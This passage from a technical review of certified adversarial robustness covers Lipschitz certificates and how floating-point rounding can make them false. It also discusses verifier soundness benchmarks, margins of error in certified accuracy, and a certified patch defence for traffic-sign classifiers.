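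*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports experimental results that are consistent with the detection rule. On SortNet, whose Lipschitz constant is known, the detector rejected every successful attack within the stated radius. On ImageNet classifiers, it rejected at least 99 per cent of the attacks, but some of those rejections are unproven because they rely on an estimated Lipschitz constant.

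The rule also works for patches, because removing a patch changes only the area it covered. If all 666 predictions agree on an incoming road sign, a single permitted patch cannot have caused the label. But a system that requires this agreement will reject many patched signs. *MRCert* (2026) sets out conditions for certifying inputs that may already contain a patch, so that the system can recover the correct label as well as detect the attack.

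Even without an attacker, a certificate can cover a wrong answer, as with the badly written 7 described earlier. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, so every point has a certificate. With ten equally common classes, its certified accuracy would be only 10 per cent.

Some papers also report the certified rate, the share of points that have a certificate whether or not the label is correct. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, gives both figures for a network trained on HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset with two classes. The network's accuracy is 71.91 per cent and its certified rate is 82.88 per cent, but only 62.69 per cent of the points are both certified and correct. Another 20.19 per cent, about 100,000 of the 500,000 test points, are certified with the wrong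 label, and these make up nearly three quarters of the network's mistakes.

Cullen and colleagues also argue that attackers can use certificates to avoid searching where no adversarial example exists. This is a good reason not to publish a radius with every prediction. But most certificates assume the attacker knows the weights, and such an attacker can usually compute the radius anyway. The certificate still holds when the attacker knows the radius.

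Cullen and colleagues worry more broadly that users who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other protections. This is a prediction about behaviour, and they call for studies of it. Their title is accurate, since a certificate at a stated radius does not make a system secure. But it does guarantee that an attacker who cannot exceed that radius cannot change the label.

### Exact numbers and rounded ones

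Most proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round the result of almost every operation. Networks commonly run in float32, a format with about seven significant decimal digits. In 2021, Jia and Rinard showed that rounding can produce false certificates. As Murray recounts, the verifier declares an input robust, but the running network classifies a nearby input differently. Complete verifiers are vulnerable because they certify a point even when its worst-case margin is barely above zero, and a tiny rounding error can make that margin negative.

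A Lipschitz certificate usually leaves more room for rounding errors, because it overestimates how fast the margin can fall. Murray tested whether that room is enough. The certifier used exact fractions and had a formal proof of correctness, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network.

The first search started from test images of three datasets, crossed the decision boundary with an attack, and then moved back towards the original image in smaller and smaller steps. It found 30 false certificates for each network, but their radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. When the same networks ran in float16, a less precise format, the radii rose to between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³.

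The second search used ordinary test images and the standard ℓ2 radii (0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10). Both images in each pair had to have whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255. This search found no false certificates. It used PGD, so it could have missed some, but most certified images had larger margins than they needed, and the rounding errors were tiny.

The result changes if an attacker chooses the weights. Suppose two classes have scores of 0.33 and 0.29, and the network adds 1,000,000 to each score and later subtracts it. In exact arithmetic the scores would stay the same, but float32 numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so both scores become 0.3125 and the margin of 0.04 disappears.

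Murray sabotaged the MNIST network in a similar way, by adding a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still verified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, the search found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9 per cent of that network's certificates. Someone who buys a network from an untrusted supplier could therefore rerun an exact certifier, get the promised result and still have false certificates.

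A sound check has to allow for rounding twice, once at the original input x and once at whatever input the attacker chooses:

$$m(x) > L\,\epsilon + E_x + E_{\text{ball}}$$

Here m(x) is the margin the computer reports, L is the Lipschitz constant of the margin in exact arithmetic, E_x bounds the rounding error in the margin at x, and E_ball bounds it at every input in the ball of radius ε around x. Subtracting E_x from m(x) gives a lower bound on the exact margin at x. Then subtracting Lε gives a lower bound on the exact margin anywhere in the ball, and also subtracting E_ball gives a lower bound on the margin the computer will report there.

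The table shows the share of test points that are both correctly classified and certified. The last column uses an extra run of the network in float64, a more precise format, to tighten the error bounds.

| Dataset | Assuming exact arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | Allowing for rounding, with a float64 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
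| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |

The new check rejected every false certificate the searches had found, and it certified nothing on the three sabotaged networks. It takes a few milliseconds per input. On CIFAR-10, 19 per cent of the points lost their certificates because the error bounds grow with the size of the input, and a CIFAR-10 picture is large compared with a radius of 0.141. The loss does not mean that all these certificates were false. A network with the same design for handwritten characters lost less than one percentage point. The check loses no certificates when the networks run in float64, but it certifies no points in float16.

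Rounding can also affect the certifier's calculation. Murray cites a 2024 paper in which Jin and colleagues showed that rounding can inflate a computed radius, and found adversarial examples within the inflated radius. Many well-known verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, nnenum and NNV, assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own computation. AD-CERT's 35.84 per cent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes from α,β-CROWN, so it depends on this assumption.

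For a network the user trained, Murray's results suggest that rounding is a minor risk at standard radii, at least for Lipschitz certificates. The user should still certify the network in the number format it will run in, because converting float32 weights to float16 after certification produces a slightly different network, and the old proofs do not apply to it.

### Errors in the verifier

Bugs in a verifier can also produce false certificates. Tests on ordinary networks may miss them, because when a verifier reports that a point is safe and no attack succeeds there, the correct answer may be unknown. A benchmark therefore needs points that are known to be unsafe but are hard to attack. Many verifiers run a quick attack first, and they would report an easy counterexample without starting the proof.

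*SoundnessBench* (2024) trains counterexamples into networks. Each network learns to give wrong answers on a few chosen inputs and correct, stable answers on most others, which makes the counterexamples hard for gradient attacks to find. The benchmark contains 26 networks with 206 of these counterexamples. The networks include convolutional networks and vision transformers, and some use smooth activations instead of ReLUs.

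The 2025 verification contest included a version of this test. Kaulen and colleagues state that every problem in that version has a counterexample, so a tool that reports any of them as safe probably contains a bug. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a new version that adds a residual network.

A verifier that passes has made no mistake on these networks, but it may still have a bug in an operation they do not use. Attacking the certified points is an additional check that takes little compute, and counterexamples exposed NNV's errors in the 2025 contest. A second verifier with separately written code is a stronger check than another attack, since the hidden counterexamples show that attacks can miss a bug.

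### From one point to a population

Certified accuracy on a test set is an exact count for those points and an estimate for new ones. If the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images are a random sample, the 95 per cent margin of error for AD-CERT's 35.84 per cent is

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.3584 \times 0.6416}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0094$$

or 0.94 percentage points. The certified share of similar new images should therefore lie between about 34.9 and 36.8 per cent. This range does not include the variation between training runs.

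Comparing two networks on the same images requires a different calculation, because only the images on which their results differ count toward the difference. Suppose the results differ on 1,000 of the 10,000 images, and one network certifies 43 more than the other. The difference is 0.43 percentage points with a margin of error of about 0.62, so the ranking could reverse on new images.

The margin of error is much larger for small groups within the sample. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), a study of medical decisions, has the same statistical problem, although it does not involve attacks. It tests a system that recommends actions for skin lesions and must keep its rate of severe errors below a set limit. The overall error rate on the test set was 0.87 per cent. For melanoma, with 302 cases, the data could show only that the rate was below 4.88 per cent. For squamous cell carcinoma, with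 42 cases, the upper bound was 21.56 per cent. The data therefore supported a limit of 5 per cent for the whole sample and for melanoma, but not for squamous cell carcinoma.

Even a perfect result on 42 cases would not have been enough, because with a true error rate of 6.9 per cent, 42 cases would still produce no errors about one time in twenty. By the same calculation, it takes roughly 300 cases without an error to show that the rate is below 1 per cent. Measuring certified accuracy for a rare disease or an uncommon road sign therefore requires a separate sample of such cases.

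These margins of error do not account for a change in the kind of data. Cullen and colleagues note that results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet may not carry over to other datasets. The same radius can also mean different things in different datasets, since a radius of 2 may contain all the other images in one and no other clean image in another.

An operator can certify new inputs as they arrive, because the calculation needs only the predicted label. The certificate is valid even if the new data look nothing like the test set, but the operator then has no good estimate of how often the predicted label is correct. The operator can also track the share of inputs that are certified over time without the correct labels, and a sudden fall may indicate an attack or a change in the data. This monitoring is easy with Murray's check, which takes milliseconds, but impractical with a complete verifier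 that may need 1,000 seconds per picture.

### Reading a claim about traffic signs

Saxena and colleagues report that their best system has a certified accuracy of 60.0 per cent on traffic signs and an accuracy of 85.7 per cent "under real adversarial patches". They trained each of their two classifiers, a small convolutional network and a larger ResNet-50, both normally and on pictures partly hidden by PatchCleanser's masks.

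| Network and training | Defended, no patch | Certified | Undefended, with patches | Defended, with patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, normal | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small network, with masks | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, normal | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, with masks | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

The certificates apply only to the complete system, which needs between 36 and 666 predictions per picture, so a car that runs the ResNet-50 alone to save time has no certificates for its predictions.

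The threat model allows one square patch of 20 × 20 pixels anywhere on a picture of 128 × 128 pixels. It excludes two stickers or a larger one. All the patches in the experiments were digital, which limits what the attack figures show. The certificate also covers a printed sticker if it changes only pixels inside the square. A shadow or reflection outside the square would break this condition, and so would a closer view that makes the sticker larger than the square.

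The proof compares predictions on identical masked pictures, so rounding is not a concern as long as certification and use run on the same software and hardware. The computer then performs the same operations on the same numbers.

The figure of 85.7 per cent is limited evidence of robustness because the attack was not adapted to the defence. Saxena and colleagues optimised each patch for 100 steps at one random position to fool the undefended classifier. An adaptive attacker would also choose the position and design the patch to mislead the masked predictions. The figure is still a valid upper limit, so the true robust accuracy on these pictures lies between 60.0 and 85.7 per cent. Of the 2,000 test pictures, 1,200 have certificates, 286 were misclassified under attack and 514 remain undecided. For the small network, the range is 53.5 to 80.9 per cent.

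The 2,000 pictures were chosen at random from 12,630, which gives the certified accuracy a margin of error of about two percentage points. Each network was trained only once, so the variation between training runs is unknown. The pictures show German signs, and the result may not hold for signs from other countries.

The certificates may also be very unevenly distributed among the signs. The normally trained small network had no certificates for the 651 speed-limit signs in the sample, because a single mask can hide the digits that distinguish 30 from 80. Training with masks reduced this problem, but Saxena and colleagues do not report the share of speed-limit signs certified afterwards, which anyone planning to use the system on those signs needs to know first. The sample has 1,349 other signs, so a total of 1,200 certificates would be possible even if no speed-limit sign had one.
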